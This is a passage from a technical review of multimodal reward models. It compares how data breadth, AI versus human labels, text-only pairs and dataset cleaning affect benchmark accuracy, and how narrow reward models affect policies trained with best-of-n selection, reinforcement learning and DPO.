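Both reward models had the same parent model. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on LLaVA-RLHF from this parent for an experiment on policies, but they don't report its pairwise accuracy. Testing this reward model on the 170 pairs would have removed the differences in parent and output format from the comparison.

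A controlled experiment would change one feature at a time while keeping the parent model, the number of pairs and the training settings fixed. Much of it could use MM-RLHF's existing pairs.

| Feature to vary | First reward model | Second reward model | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of questions | Pairs from photograph clusters only | Pairs from all image clusters | None |
| Labeller | Human rankings | GPT-4o's rankings of the same answers | Machine labels |
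| Source of answers | Small models from 2023 | MM-RLHF's four answer models | Human rankings of the older models' answers |
| Critiques | Scoring layer only | Critique, then score | None |

The first comparison matters most for the claim about narrow data. Researchers could train one reward model on 10,000 pairs about everyday photographs and another on 10,000 pairs from the full range of images, with the same mix of question formats in each. The annotators and answer models would be the same, so a difference in the reward models' performance on mathematics or charts would have to come from the questions and images.

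Testing the first two features separately and together would take four reward models, trained on narrow or broad questions with human or machine labels. If broad questions helped equally with both kinds of label, human labels would not be needed to fix the overfitting. If they helped only with human labels, that would support Zhang and colleagues' view that the combination matters.

The test also needs enough pairs from outside MM-RLHF. Multimodal RewardBench has 514 mathematics pairs. If two reward models disagree on 30% of these, the difference between their accuracies has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The experiment would need several training runs per dataset, since the results for the plain scoring layer show how much training settings can matter.

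Finally, if broader data didn't improve LLaVA-OV-7B's judgments in mathematics, the reason could again be that the model lacks the skill. Repeating the comparison with a parent model that answers most of the math problems correctly would test whether varied preference data teaches a reward model to use a skill it already has.

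## Other ways of widening the data: AI labels, text-only pairs and filtering

MM-RLHF changed both the range of questions and the labeller, so its results don't show which change a reward model needs. Other developers have tried cheaper methods. Some mixed many kinds of question but used AI models to supply most of the labels. Others trained on text-only preference pairs or corrected faulty pairs in existing datasets. Several of the resulting reward models score far higher than MM-RLHF-Reward on visual mathematics, with few or no new human rankings.

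The most informative results come from ablations, in which one team removes or replaces a single ingredient and retrains the model. In these ablations, text-only pairs and more carefully built pairs both helped, but adding unmodified public datasets lowered overall accuracy.

### Broad mixtures with AI or mixed labels

IXC-2.5-Reward, a scalar reward model with 7 billion parameters that covers text, images and video, appeared in January 2025, a month before MM-RLHF. According to *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the developers of IXC-2.5-Reward generated its labels automatically, using GPT-4o and functions that verify answers. *DT2IT-MRM* points out that a single model wrote all the worse answers in the parts of this data on general and text-rich images, so a reward model can learn to recognise that model's style.

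Skywork-VL Reward uses a more varied mixture of data. Its sources include LLaVA-Critic's 113,000 training examples, 80,000 text-only pairs and 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V. Wang, Wang and colleagues added about 50,000 comparisons of their own on mathematics (35%), physics (25%), chemistry (20%), biology (15%) and other subjects. Human annotators judged these for correctness and quality of reasoning.

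They also filtered the public data. After removing duplicates, near-duplicates and pairs with doubtful labels, they trained a temporary reward model on the remaining 200,000 or so pairs. Where that model gave the better answer a low score, or hardly distinguished the two answers, GPT-4o wrote a new better answer. The final dataset has about 190,000 pairs, 70% of them with images. The rewriting makes the labels more reliable, but because GPT-4o wrote many of the better answers, it could also create a new text-only shortcut.

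On VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs, IXC-2.5-Reward scored 62.9% and Skywork-VL Reward scored 61.0%, both slightly higher than MM-RLHF-Reward's 57.6%. Each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the differences may be due to chance. The results give no sign that human rankings made MM-RLHF-Reward better at judging reasoning.

Skywork-VL Reward is a second case in which broader data brought no visible gain in reasoning. Its parent model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 63.0% on the same reasoning pairs when prompted to judge. Training raised accuracy on hallucination from 42.0% to 80.0% and on general questions from 43.4% to 66.0%, but reasoning fell by 2 points despite the 50,000 science comparisons in the training data. As with MM-RLHF-Reward, the comparison isn't quite fair, because it is between a prompted judge and a scoring layer.

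*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) widened the grading criteria as well as the subjects. Its 248,000 general pairs include about 133,000 on questions about images and 50,000 text-only pairs, and the rest compare generated images or videos. Another 69,000 pairs come with a stated criterion. For these, GPT-4o wrote a preference a user might have, such as for short answers, and marked which answer satisfied it, and three other models then checked the label. The same two answers can therefore have opposite labels under different criteria.

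The scalar model trained on this mixture scored 60.4% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs, again close to MM-RLHF-Reward. Jin and colleagues also trained versions on parts of the data and tested them on their own benchmark, where a judge may declare a tie. On questions about images, accuracy was 54.7% after training on text-only pairs and 59.6% after training on pairs about image questions. Training on all the data raised it to 60.2%, so the other kinds of data added only 0.6 points.

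Removing the pairs with stated criteria had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy on image questions from 60.2% to 49.8%. However, every question in this benchmark states a criterion, which favours reward models trained to follow one. The result suggests that training on varied criteria helps when the criteria also vary in use, but it provides little evidence about mathematics.

### What text-only pairs can teach

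RoVRM (2024) was an early visual reward model that supplemented its image-based preference pairs with text-only ones. According to Wang, Huo and colleagues, who build on it in *MSRL*, RoVRM showed that captions can help transfer what a model learns from text to visual tasks.

Judging a solution to a visual mathematics problem involves reading the figure, doing algebra and arithmetic, and checking whether each step follows from the last. Text-only pairs can teach all of these skills except reading the figure, and there are far more preference pairs for text than for images. If the parent model can already read the figure but is weak at judging the reasoning, text-only training may help.

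Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this in *BaseReward* by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one dataset at a time. The table shows percentage accuracy for three text-only datasets and two with images.

| Trained on | Pairs | Images | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | Multimodal RewardBench, knowledge | Multimodal RewardBench, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Hard | 63,000 | No | 62.6 | 66.0 | 76.7 |
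| Tulu-3 | 65,000 | No | 60.4 | 64.4 | 72.8 |
| Olmo-2 | 378,000 | No | 57.6 | 65.4 | 73.9 |
| MMPR | 2 million | Yes | 95.5 | 59.2 | 75.1 |
| R1-Reward mixture | 200,000 | Yes | 78.4 | 68.4 | 79.0 |

On visual mathematics, 63,000 text-only pairs worked about as well as MMPR's 2 million pairs. All three text-only datasets also beat MMPR on knowledge. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the mathematics gains to the large amount of mathematics in the text data. On hallucination, which requires checking an answer against the picture, the text-only datasets were at least 16 points behind the two datasets with images.

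This is strong evidence that a reward model can judge mathematics about charts and diagrams without having any in its preference data. It is also indirect evidence that broader data helps, since these text datasets contain mathematics that the common image datasets lack.

The same experiments appear to include reasoning scores on VL-RewardBench, but these are probably unreliable. For all four text-only datasets with separate scores, the reasoning score equals the average of the hallucination and general scores, to within rounding, which is very unlikely for real measurements. In *BaseReward*'s rows for the image datasets, the overall score is the average of the three categories. If that also holds for the text-only datasets, their true reasoning scores would be between about 42% and 60%, much less impressive than the results for mathematics.

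Text-only data doesn't always help. A reward model trained on SHP, a set of 348,000 text-only pairs, scored only 35.9% on VL-RewardBench, although SHP had transferred well in Pukdee and colleagues' test on text. The model trained on MMIF, a set of 22,000 multimodal pairs, also did badly, scoring 43.2%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suspect that both datasets have limited diversity or poor quality, and left them out of their final mixture, which has 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets, four of them text-only.

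### Text first, then a few images

Wang, Huo and colleagues use much more text than image data in *MSRL*, a training method for generative reward models. It starts from a vision-language model and has three stages:

1. The model learns to write out its reasoning from 40,000 text examples. Reinforcement learning on 400,000 text-only preference pairs follows, with one point for a verdict that matches the label and one for the correct format.
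2. The model trains on 20,000 multimodal preference examples in which captions by GPT-5 replace the images and videos. It also learns to reproduce a caption and a judgment when it sees only the picture.
3. Reinforcement learning continues on 20,000 examples with the images and videos restored.

In the second stage, the model itself judges each pair several times from the caption, and the majority verdict becomes the label. The procedure keeps the most confident judgment that agrees with the majority and trains the model to write it from the picture. This transfers a way of reasoning from text to images, but if most of the judgments for a pair are wrong, the model trains on a wrong judgment.

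The table shows percentage accuracy on VL-RewardBench for reward models trained from InternVL3.5-8B. The baseline is a generative reward model trained on the same multimodal pairs without the text-only pairs.

| Version | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| All three stages | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Without the text stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
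| Without the final image stage | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

The text stage accounts for about 7 of the 9 points gained over the baseline. It helped most with general questions, where removing it lowered the score by 13 points. The drop in reasoning was 4 points, which is within the margin of error. The final stage, the only one that uses reinforcement learning with real images, added about 3 points on average. Wang, Huo and colleagues found that 5,000 multimodal examples in this stage still brought substantial gains, so a model with good text training may need few pairs with images.

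The results on Multimodal RewardBench are less clear for mathematics. MSRL raised accuracy on knowledge from 67.6% to 72.8% and on safety from 84.3% to 96.4%, but a combined score for general questions, mathematics and coding fell from 65.7% to 64.2%. With a 4-billion-parameter parent model, the combined score rose from 51.5% to 56.2%. Mathematics has no separate score here, so these results can't confirm that text training improves judgment of visual mathematics.

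MSRL's text stage also can't improve the model's visual perception, because it freezes the image encoder and the layer that connects it to the language model. Suppose an answer about a bar chart gives third-quarter sales as 40 and fourth-quarter sales as 35, then concludes that sales peaked in the fourth quarter. A reward model trained on text can learn to catch that contradiction. But if the answer misreads the fourth bar as 45, the conclusion follows from the false number, and the reward model needs the chart to detect the error. A caption is enough only if it includes the heights of the bars.

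### Better pairs instead of more pairs

*DT2IT-MRM* (April 2026) holds that existing preference datasets contain too many misleading pairs. It introduces 337,000 single-image pairs with AI labels, built in a way that removes some common text cues.

Each question comes with a reference answer from an existing dataset. One model, chosen at random from a pool of six, writes all the candidate answers to a question, so the better and worse answers usually share a style. GPT-5.2 then sees the reference answer and scores each candidate from 0 to 10 on six criteria, including accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. It also decides how much each criterion should count. The overall score is

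score = the sum over the six criteria of (weight × criterion score).

If all the candidates are poor, a commercial model uses the reference answer to write a better one. If all are good, the original model produces a worse one by answering again from a noisy copy of the image. Both answers in such a pair come from the same model, and the mistake comes from the degraded image, so these pairs should require a reward model to use the image.

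GPT-5.2 scores the candidate answers twice, once side by side and once separately. The procedure keeps a pair only if both rounds rank the answers the same way, which reduces the influence of answer order. For instance, it drops a pair if one answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8 side by side but loses by 6.5 to 6.9 when scored separately.

Applying this check cut the dataset from 405,000 pairs to 337,000 but raised accuracy from 75.6% to 77.7% on VL-RewardBench and from 77.2% to 78.8% on Multimodal RewardBench. The amount of data mattered less, since the reward model still scored 75.9% and 78.0% on the two benchmarks when trained on only 50,000 of the final pairs.

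The developers then added 133,000 pairs made from human comparisons of generated images, and cleaned five public datasets: RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID, WildVision-Battle and MM-RLHF. The cleaning works as follows:

1. Several reward models vote on each pair. Among the pairs where the vote goes against the label, the half with the strongest disagreement have their labels reversed.
2. The team's own reward model scores the pairs and keeps those whose labels it agrees with.
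3. Several vision-language models judge the remaining pairs in both orders. The majority verdict becomes the label, and tied pairs are thrown out.

After cleaning some of the datasets, the team trains a new reward model on the result and uses it in another round. The table shows percentage accuracy with and without cleaning.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
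|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs only | 470,000 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 84.7 |
| New pairs and uncleaned public data | 942,000 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 92.9 |
| New pairs and cleaned public data | 929,000 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |

Doubling the data with uncleaned public datasets lowered accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench by 5 points. The rise on MM-RLHF's benchmark is unsurprising because the added data include MM-RLHF itself. The cleaned mixture has only 13,000 fewer pairs than the uncleaned one, so most of the improvement from cleaning probably came from changed labels.

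This supports the view that label error, one of the rival explanations for bad rankings, contributes to them. It also suggests that combining datasets for breadth has limited benefits. Even after cleaning, adding the five public datasets left the Multimodal RewardBench score unchanged at 79.3%, though it raised the VL-RewardBench score by 4 points.

If all the reward models in a filter misread charts in the same way, the filter will override correct labels on charts, and the next reward model will be trained on the wrong ones. The third step reduces this risk by using judgments from other vision-language models, but these don't cover pairs whose labels the first step has already reversed to agree with the reward models.

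### Training without preference labels

Of these methods, the scoring head that Li, Fan and colleagues trained on altered captions relies least on labels. It has 2,048 parameters, compared with 2 billion in the parent model, and its input is the average of the internal states over all the answer's tokens, not just the state at the last one. Training processes eight captions at a time and compares each original with all eight altered captions. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over these 64 pairs, with each gap between scores first multiplied by 0.1. Only eight of the pairs compare a caption with its own altered version.

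The method takes very little compute. A computer can create 22,000 altered captions in 10 seconds, and training the head takes about a thousandth of the compute of training the whole model. Li, Fan and colleagues found that reading an intermediate layer of the 4-billion-parameter model instead of the last one raised accuracy by 5.8 points. They chose the layer using the labels in Multimodal RewardBench, so VL-RewardBench is the fairer test.

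Both texts in a pair also need to have the same author. When Li, Fan and colleagues trained a head to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images, it scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, presumably because it had learned something about who wrote the text.

The mathematics results are surprising for a method that uses only captions. With the head, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reached 71.6% accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Without it, choosing the answer to which the same model assigned a higher probability gave 58.2%. The captions can't have taught the model mathematics, so the head, despite being trained on very narrow preference data, must have drawn on an ability the model already had.

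The effect wasn't universal. With GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from another family, the same procedure lowered accuracy on mathematics from 61.1% to 56.2% and on knowledge from 57.3% to 51.4%. On VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen head beat its baseline by 4 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Narrow data can be enough for some parent models and subjects, but developers can't assume it will be.

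### Trained reward models compared

The table lists the main reward models by date, with percentage accuracy by category. Skywork-VL Reward's scores on Multimodal RewardBench and Omni-Reward's scores on VL-RewardBench come from *DT2IT-MRM*, which tested the released models. MSRL has no separate scores for mathematics and coding.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Labels | Parent model | VL-RewardBench: general / hallucination / reasoning | Multimodal RewardBench: knowledge / mathematics / coding |
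|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward, January 2025 | Text, images and video | GPT-4o and automatic checks | InternLM-XComposer2.5-7B | 84.7 / 62.5 / 62.9 | 56.8 / 63.0 / 50.5 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward, February 2025 | 120,000; images, video and safety | Human | LLaVA-OV-7B | 45.0 / 50.5 / 57.6 | 54.3 / 58.4 / 57.9 |
| Skywork-VL Reward, May 2025 | 190,000; images, text and science | AI and human | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.0 / 80.0 / 61.0 | 67.0 / 70.6 / 62.0 |
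| BaseReward, September 2025 | 2.8 million; images and text | AI and human | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.6 / 92.2 / 81.8 (disputed) | 70.6 / 82.7 / 50.3 |
| Omni-Reward, October 2025 | 317,000; text, images, video and stated criteria | AI and human | MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 51.4 / 81.4 / 61.5 | 66.7 / 71.0 / 48.5 |
| MSRL, March 2026 | 400,000 text; 20,000 multimodal | From existing datasets | InternVL3.5-8B | 75.4 / 78.2 / 74.2 | 72.8 / – / – |
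| DT2IT-MRM, April 2026 | 929,000; one or more images | Mostly AI, with cleaned public labels | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.5 / 91.3 / 72.6 | 71.0 / 84.4 / 52.9 |
| DT2IT-MRM, April 2026 | The same | The same | Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.0 / 91.3 / 76.7 | 75.7 / 87.0 / 52.6 |
| Label-free scoring head, October 2026 | 15,000 altered captions | None | Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.5 / 81.0 / 66.3 | 64.3 / 73.9 / 56.7 |

Differences between rows are a poor guide to the value of the data, because the parent models improved over the same period. The scoring method also affects the results. With the same data and parent model, Zhang, Yang and colleagues raised the average on VL-RewardBench from 70.3% to 75.6% by using two scoring layers instead of one.

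Three of the models in the table are built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Among them, DT2IT-MRM beats Skywork-VL Reward by 14 points on mathematics and 12 on reasoning. More data or better-built pairs could explain this. Skywork-VL Reward is 9 points ahead on coding, where *DT2IT-MRM* attributes its low score to a lack of code-related pairs. Coding may be a subject that the preference data has to include.

Some published scores are also doubtful. *DT2IT-MRM* notes that BaseReward's category scores on VL-RewardBench don't match its overall accuracy. Weighted by the number of pairs in each category, they average about 86%, but the reported overall figure is 82.2%. If the other scores are right, the reasoning score would be about 66%, not 81.8%. Omni-Reward's published score for general questions was 81.5%, compared with 51.4% in the later test, though its reasoning score hardly changed.

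R1-Reward, a generative reward model, fell furthest, from a published coding score of 79.6% to 27.5% when *DT2IT-MRM* retested it. *DT2IT-MRM* reports that the original evaluation always put the better answer first, which would help any judge that favours the first position. It also found that the model often repeated itself until no verdict could be extracted, so the lower score may understate how well it judges code. Either way, the published score is no longer good evidence that a reward model can judge code without new coding pairs.

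The most important new test is of LLaVA-Critic, the model that prompted the original claim of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues had reported that it scored 45% at best on the 170 pairs in MM-RLHF-RewardBench, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. *DT2IT-MRM* reports 74.1% for the released LLaVA-Critic, with 66.7% on multiple choice and 81.1% on long answers. That matches GPT-4o's original score and exceeds GPT-5.2's 68.2% in the new test.

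The two tests probably handled prompts or ties differently. LLaVA-Critic doesn't consistently score higher in the new results. It gets 33.2% on the short visual questions in Multimodal RewardBench, while *MSRL* lists 69.4%. Still, if a change in procedure can remove the whole gap between LLaVA-Critic and GPT-4o, the original result is weak evidence that LLaVA-Critic had overfitted.

### Human labels against AI labels

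None of these studies compared reward models trained on human labels with ones trained on AI labels for the same answers, so none isolates the value of human rankings. *DT2IT-MRM* comes closest, as it trained reward models on equal numbers of pairs from different datasets. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Pairs | Labels | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
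|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 50,000 | Human | 51.2 | 75.7 | 94.7 |
| DT2IT-MRM's new pairs | 50,000 | GPT-5.2 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| VLFeedback | 317,000 | GPT-4V | 63.4 | 74.9 | 81.8 |
| DT2IT-MRM's new pairs | 317,000 | GPT-5.2 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 80.6 |

With 50,000 pairs each, the human-ranked data did much better on MM-RLHF's own benchmark and worse on the two outside ones. The datasets also have different questions and answers, so the labels may not explain the results. In MM-RLHF, the better answer often comes from a stronger model, and a reward model can learn that model's style even if people ranked the answers carefully.

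MM-RLHF also did not clearly improve on VLFeedback, one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues considered too limited. It was less than a point ahead on Multimodal RewardBench and 12 points behind on VL-RewardBench. VLFeedback had six times as many pairs in this test, though its size had made little difference in earlier experiments.

Human rankings are therefore not necessary for high accuracy on these two benchmarks, including on their mathematics questions. GPT-5.2 had the advantage of a reference answer, which earlier AI labellers lacked, so much of its mathematics labelling involved comparing responses with a known result. The benchmarks' own mathematics labels come from the same kind of comparison.

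People may still be better than AI at labelling questions that have no good reference answer. For example, if a dataset gave a number as the reference answer to the unsolvable geometry problem in *MM-RLHF*, GPT-5.2 would probably reward solutions that reached that number. Benchmarks built from questions with known answers can't measure how often this happens.

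## What a narrow reward model does to the model it trains

A narrow reward model can make a policy's answers worse. When Li, Wen and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, one trained on RLHF-V lowered the policy's score on a test of combined skills, and one trained on POVID lowered its score on open-ended questions. In another team's experiment, reinforcement learning with a POVID-trained reward model collapsed. Narrow reward models have also produced useful DPO pairs for conversation, though even an untrained judge gave most of the benefit there. For mathematics and charts, developers can often train without a learned reward model by checking answers against a key.

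### Picking the best of 64 answers

Li, Wen and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question in three benchmarks. A reward model scored the answers, and GPT-4o graded the highest-scoring one. MM-Vet tests skills such as recognition, reading and knowledge in combination, LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness on open-ended questions, and MMHal-V tests for hallucination. The reweighted versions were trained with the method that gives more weight to pairs whose wording misleads a text-only model. Higher scores are better on all three benchmarks.

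| Reward model trained on | Version | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | Standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback | Reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID | Standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID | Reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | Standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V | Reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

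The standard reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the policy's MM-Vet score by 3.5 points, and the one trained on POVID lowered its LLaVA-Bench score by 3.7. Better answers were available, because the VLFeedback reward model chose from the same policy's samples and raised the scores by about 6 and 7 points. The reward models may have done slightly less harm than these drops suggest, because answers sampled with some randomness can be worse on average than a model's usual answer. Li, Wen and colleagues don't give the score for a random choice from the 64 samples.

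All three reward models improved the hallucination score. The preference pairs in RLHF-V and POVID focus on hallucination, so the reward models trained on them helped with that fault but were unreliable elsewhere.

Accuracy on another dataset did not reliably predict which of the two reward models would do more harm. The RLHF-V model was more accurate than the POVID model on held-out VLFeedback pairs (67.5% against 60.0%), but it picked much worse answers on MM-Vet. Length might explain some of this. The better answer is usually the shorter one in POVID and the longer one in RLHF-V, and a preference for short answers would plausibly hurt most on open-ended questions. This is a guess, since Li, Wen and colleagues don't report the lengths of the chosen answers.

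Reweighting improved all nine scores and lifted both harmful results above the no-selection baseline. The largest gain was 6.5 points, for the RLHF-V model on LLaVA-Bench. Because the preference pairs stayed the same, at least part of the harm came from what the reward models had learned from them, not from a lack of broader data. The benchmarks are small and the results have no margins of error, so the smallest gains may be noise.

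Sampling more answers can make a reward model's mistakes more harmful. If 5% of a policy's answers contain a flaw that the reward model always scores highest, the chance that at least one of four samples has the flaw is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. With 64 samples it is 96%, so the reward model would nearly always pick a flawed answer. Li, Wen and colleagues found that their reweighted models held up better than the standard ones as the number of samples grew.

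LLaVA-Critic also helped select answers in the setting it was trained for. Xiong and colleagues used it to choose among five answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy. Choosing this way instead of at random raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 100.3 to 102.0 and the score on LLaVA-Wilder, a harder conversation test, from 71.6 to 74.8.

### Reinforcement learning with a narrow reward model

In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps moving towards answers the reward model scores highly, so a scoring mistake can compound. Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on POVID's images and questions using PPO and RLOO. Both algorithms were unstable and the policy's answers collapsed when the reward model was trained on POVID, but training was stable when the reward model was trained on VLFeedback.

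During reinforcement learning, the POVID reward model scored answers to images and questions from its own dataset, where it had ranked 99% of held-out pairs correctly. But it had learned to distinguish original LLaVA answers from GPT-4V's rewrites, and the policy was producing neither. Adding charts or mathematics to POVID would not have fixed this mismatch in the answers. VLFeedback's pairs compare answers that models wrote separately, which is closer to what a reward model has to do during reinforcement learning.

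The table compares the stable runs with DPO on the POVID pairs. POPE is a test for hallucinated objects.

| Training | POPE | MMHal-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 |
| DPO on POVID pairs | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 40.60 |
| PPO with the VLFeedback reward model | 87.54 | 3.09 | 80.17 | 40.51 |
| RLOO with the VLFeedback reward model | 87.17 | 2.72 | 78.72 | 42.25 |

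Training was stable, but reinforcement learning did not reliably beat DPO, and MM-Vet scores fell in all three cases. Policies that reached a higher reward did no better on the benchmarks than policies that a stronger penalty had kept closer to the starting point.

POVID's preference pairs still reduced hallucination when used for DPO. A dataset can therefore be good enough to train a policy directly but still produce a reward model that is unusable for reinforcement learning.

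The choice of questions also affected the results. DPO on VLFeedback pairs raised LLaVA-Bench to 90.55 and lowered POPE to 81.84. The reinforcement-learning runs used a VLFeedback reward model but questions from POVID, and their results followed the POVID pattern, with POPE slightly up and LLaVA-Bench slightly down. Even a broader reward model may help little if the policy is trained on a narrow set of questions.

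Amirloo and colleagues also tried a general model as the judge. Without any reward-model training, LLaVA-1.6-7B correctly ranked 82% of held-out RLHF-V pairs and 93% of POVID pairs. The reward model they trained from it on VLFeedback correctly ranked only 53% and 76%. The parent could evidently judge many of the pairs the reward model got wrong, so either the training damaged that ability or the new scoring layer didn't use it. The exact gap is uncertain because the two kinds of judge work differently, but this is some of the better evidence that a model trained on preference pairs can lose some of its parent's ability to judge responses.

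A larger general judge also helped in training. In online DPO, the policy generates new answers as it trains, and a judge labels them. With RLHF-V's questions and a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA as the judge, the policy scored 79.66 on LLaVA-Bench. With DPO on RLHF-V's fixed pairs, it scored 70.58, well below its score before DPO.

### DPO pairs from LLaVA-Critic and LLaVA-RLHF

Xiong and colleagues compared three judges as sources of DPO pairs: LLaVA-Critic, the reward model from LLaVA-RLHF, and the policy itself, LLaVA-OV-7B, with no training as a judge. The policy wrote five answers to each question in LLaVA-RLHF, and a judge chose the best and the worst. The policy trained on these pairs and then wrote new answers, for three rounds in all.

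| Judge | LLaVA-Bench | WildVision | LiveBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before DPO) | 90.7 | 54.0 | 77.1 | 3.19 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 98.6 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 3.79 |
| LLaVA-RLHF reward model | 97.5 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 4.01 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 100.3 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 3.91 |

The LLaVA-RLHF reward model was trained on about the narrowest preference data in use, 10,000 comparisons of answers about everyday photographs, and it still improved the policy on every test. It beat LLaVA-Critic on hallucination, the main criterion crowdworkers used to compare the answers. But with a 72-billion-parameter policy and judge, LLaVA-Critic won on all six benchmarks, by small margins on most.

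These benchmarks cover conversation, description and hallucination, so they show that a narrow reward model can work within the range of its training data, but not how it affects the trained model's performance at mathematics or chart reading.

They are also insensitive to the quality of the judge. LLaVA-OV-7B did badly in the MM-RLHF test, but using it as the judge here raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 7.9 points, compared with 9.6 for LLaVA-Critic, and the WildVision score by 12.6, compared with 13.3. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports a similar result. One round of DPO on a policy's own captions lowered its hallucination rate from 44.6% to 39.0% when the paper's reward model chose the pairs, and to 41.2% when the pairs were random. An improved policy is therefore weak evidence of a good reward model unless the improvement is compared with what a poor one produces.

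Xiong and colleagues compared the full LLaVA-Critic, trained on 113,000 examples, with an earlier version trained on 53,000 examples covering fewer sources and subjects. DPO with the full version as judge gave better results on five of the six benchmarks, though the largest difference was 2.2 points, on LLaVA-Bench. The full version's training data was both larger and more varied, so the gain can't be credited to variety alone.

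A narrow reward can also improve one skill while weakening others. Xiong and colleagues compared several methods on the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. The RLAIF-V method, which builds its reward from judgments of individual sentences, raised the MMHal-Bench score from 1.94 to 3.04 but lowered MM-Vet from 31.1 to 26.7 and the perception half of MME from 1,511 to 1,363. The LLaVA-RLHF reward hardly changed the conversation scores and lowered MMBench, a general test, from 64.3 to 60.4. Training on LLaVA-Critic's pairs improved the conversation scores and left the general scores about the same.

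### Why self-improvement failed in the MM-RLHF experiment

The claim about overfitting came partly from a self-improvement experiment. Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA-OV-7B write eight answers to each question in MM-RLHF, ranked the answers with different reward models, and trained the policy on the resulting DPO pairs. For comparison, they trained the same policy on MM-RLHF's human-ranked pairs. Better reward models improved the results only marginally, and training on self-generated pairs always did far worse than training on human-ranked ones.

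The paper attributes the problem to the policy's limited ability as well as to narrow reward models. In conversation and long descriptions, at least one of the policy's eight answers was usually reasonable. On some hard multiple-choice questions, however, there was no correct answer to select, and sometimes the policy gave the same wrong answer all eight times.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, and its eight answers are independent, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is

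1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

Nearly every question produces a usable pair when p is 50%. The share falls to 34% when p is 5% and to 8% when p is 1%. Real samples are less varied than independent ones, so the true shares would be lower.

The reward model's errors add to this problem. When p is 5%, about 34 out of 100 questions have one right and one wrong answer to compare. A reward model that is 60% accurate labels about 20 of these correctly and reverses 14, a surplus of only 6 or 7 correct labels, compared with 34 for a perfect reward model. Improving the reward model would therefore help a good deal, but the policy would still learn nothing about correctness from two-thirds of the questions.

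The comparison with human-ranked pairs can't separate the two explanations, because those pairs also contain answers from stronger models, so the policy was learning from better answers as well as better rankings. To isolate the effect of the reward model, annotators would have to rank the policy's own eight answers. If DPO on those rankings also did poorly, the main obstacle would be the policy's limited ability.

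Zhang and colleagues found a safer use for their own reward model. In their version of DPO, people decide which answer is better, and the reward model only sets how much the pair counts. If δ is the better answer's score minus the worse answer's score, they replace the fixed β in the DPO loss with

β(δ) = β₀ × (1 + w × (1 − exp(−kδ))),

where β₀ is 0.1 and w and k are settings. If w and k are both 0.5, a gap of 0.2 gives a β of 0.105, and a gap of 3 gives 0.139. They never let β fall below β₀, even when the reward model prefers the wrong answer. A mistaken reward model can give a pair too much or too little influence, but it can't reverse the label.

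### Benchmark accuracy and choosing a policy's answers

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. Li, Fan and colleagues tested in October 2026 whether that accuracy predicts how well a reward model selects answers. Two Qwen3-VL policies, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts. The prompts were requests for captions of photographs, questions from MathVista and MMMU, and deliberately hard questions about photographs. The reward models were small scoring heads on frozen models, and most of the heads were trained on altered captions.

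A head's benchmark accuracy did not predict how much it improved selection. On the hard questions, the head on the 2-billion-parameter model beat the one on the 8-billion-parameter model by 3.6 points, although it was less accurate on the benchmarks. The two heads trained on different halves of the altered captions had similar benchmark accuracy, but the one that was better at judging hallucination was 6.6 points worse at judging reasoning.

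Whether selection helped depended mainly on the policy's answers. On MathVista and MMMU, where the most common answer was usually right, a simple majority vote beat the scoring heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points. On the hard questions, where the majority was wrong for 32% of prompts, the two heads beat the vote by 10.8 and 7.2 points, but an untrained method that picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability also beat it, by 9.2 points.

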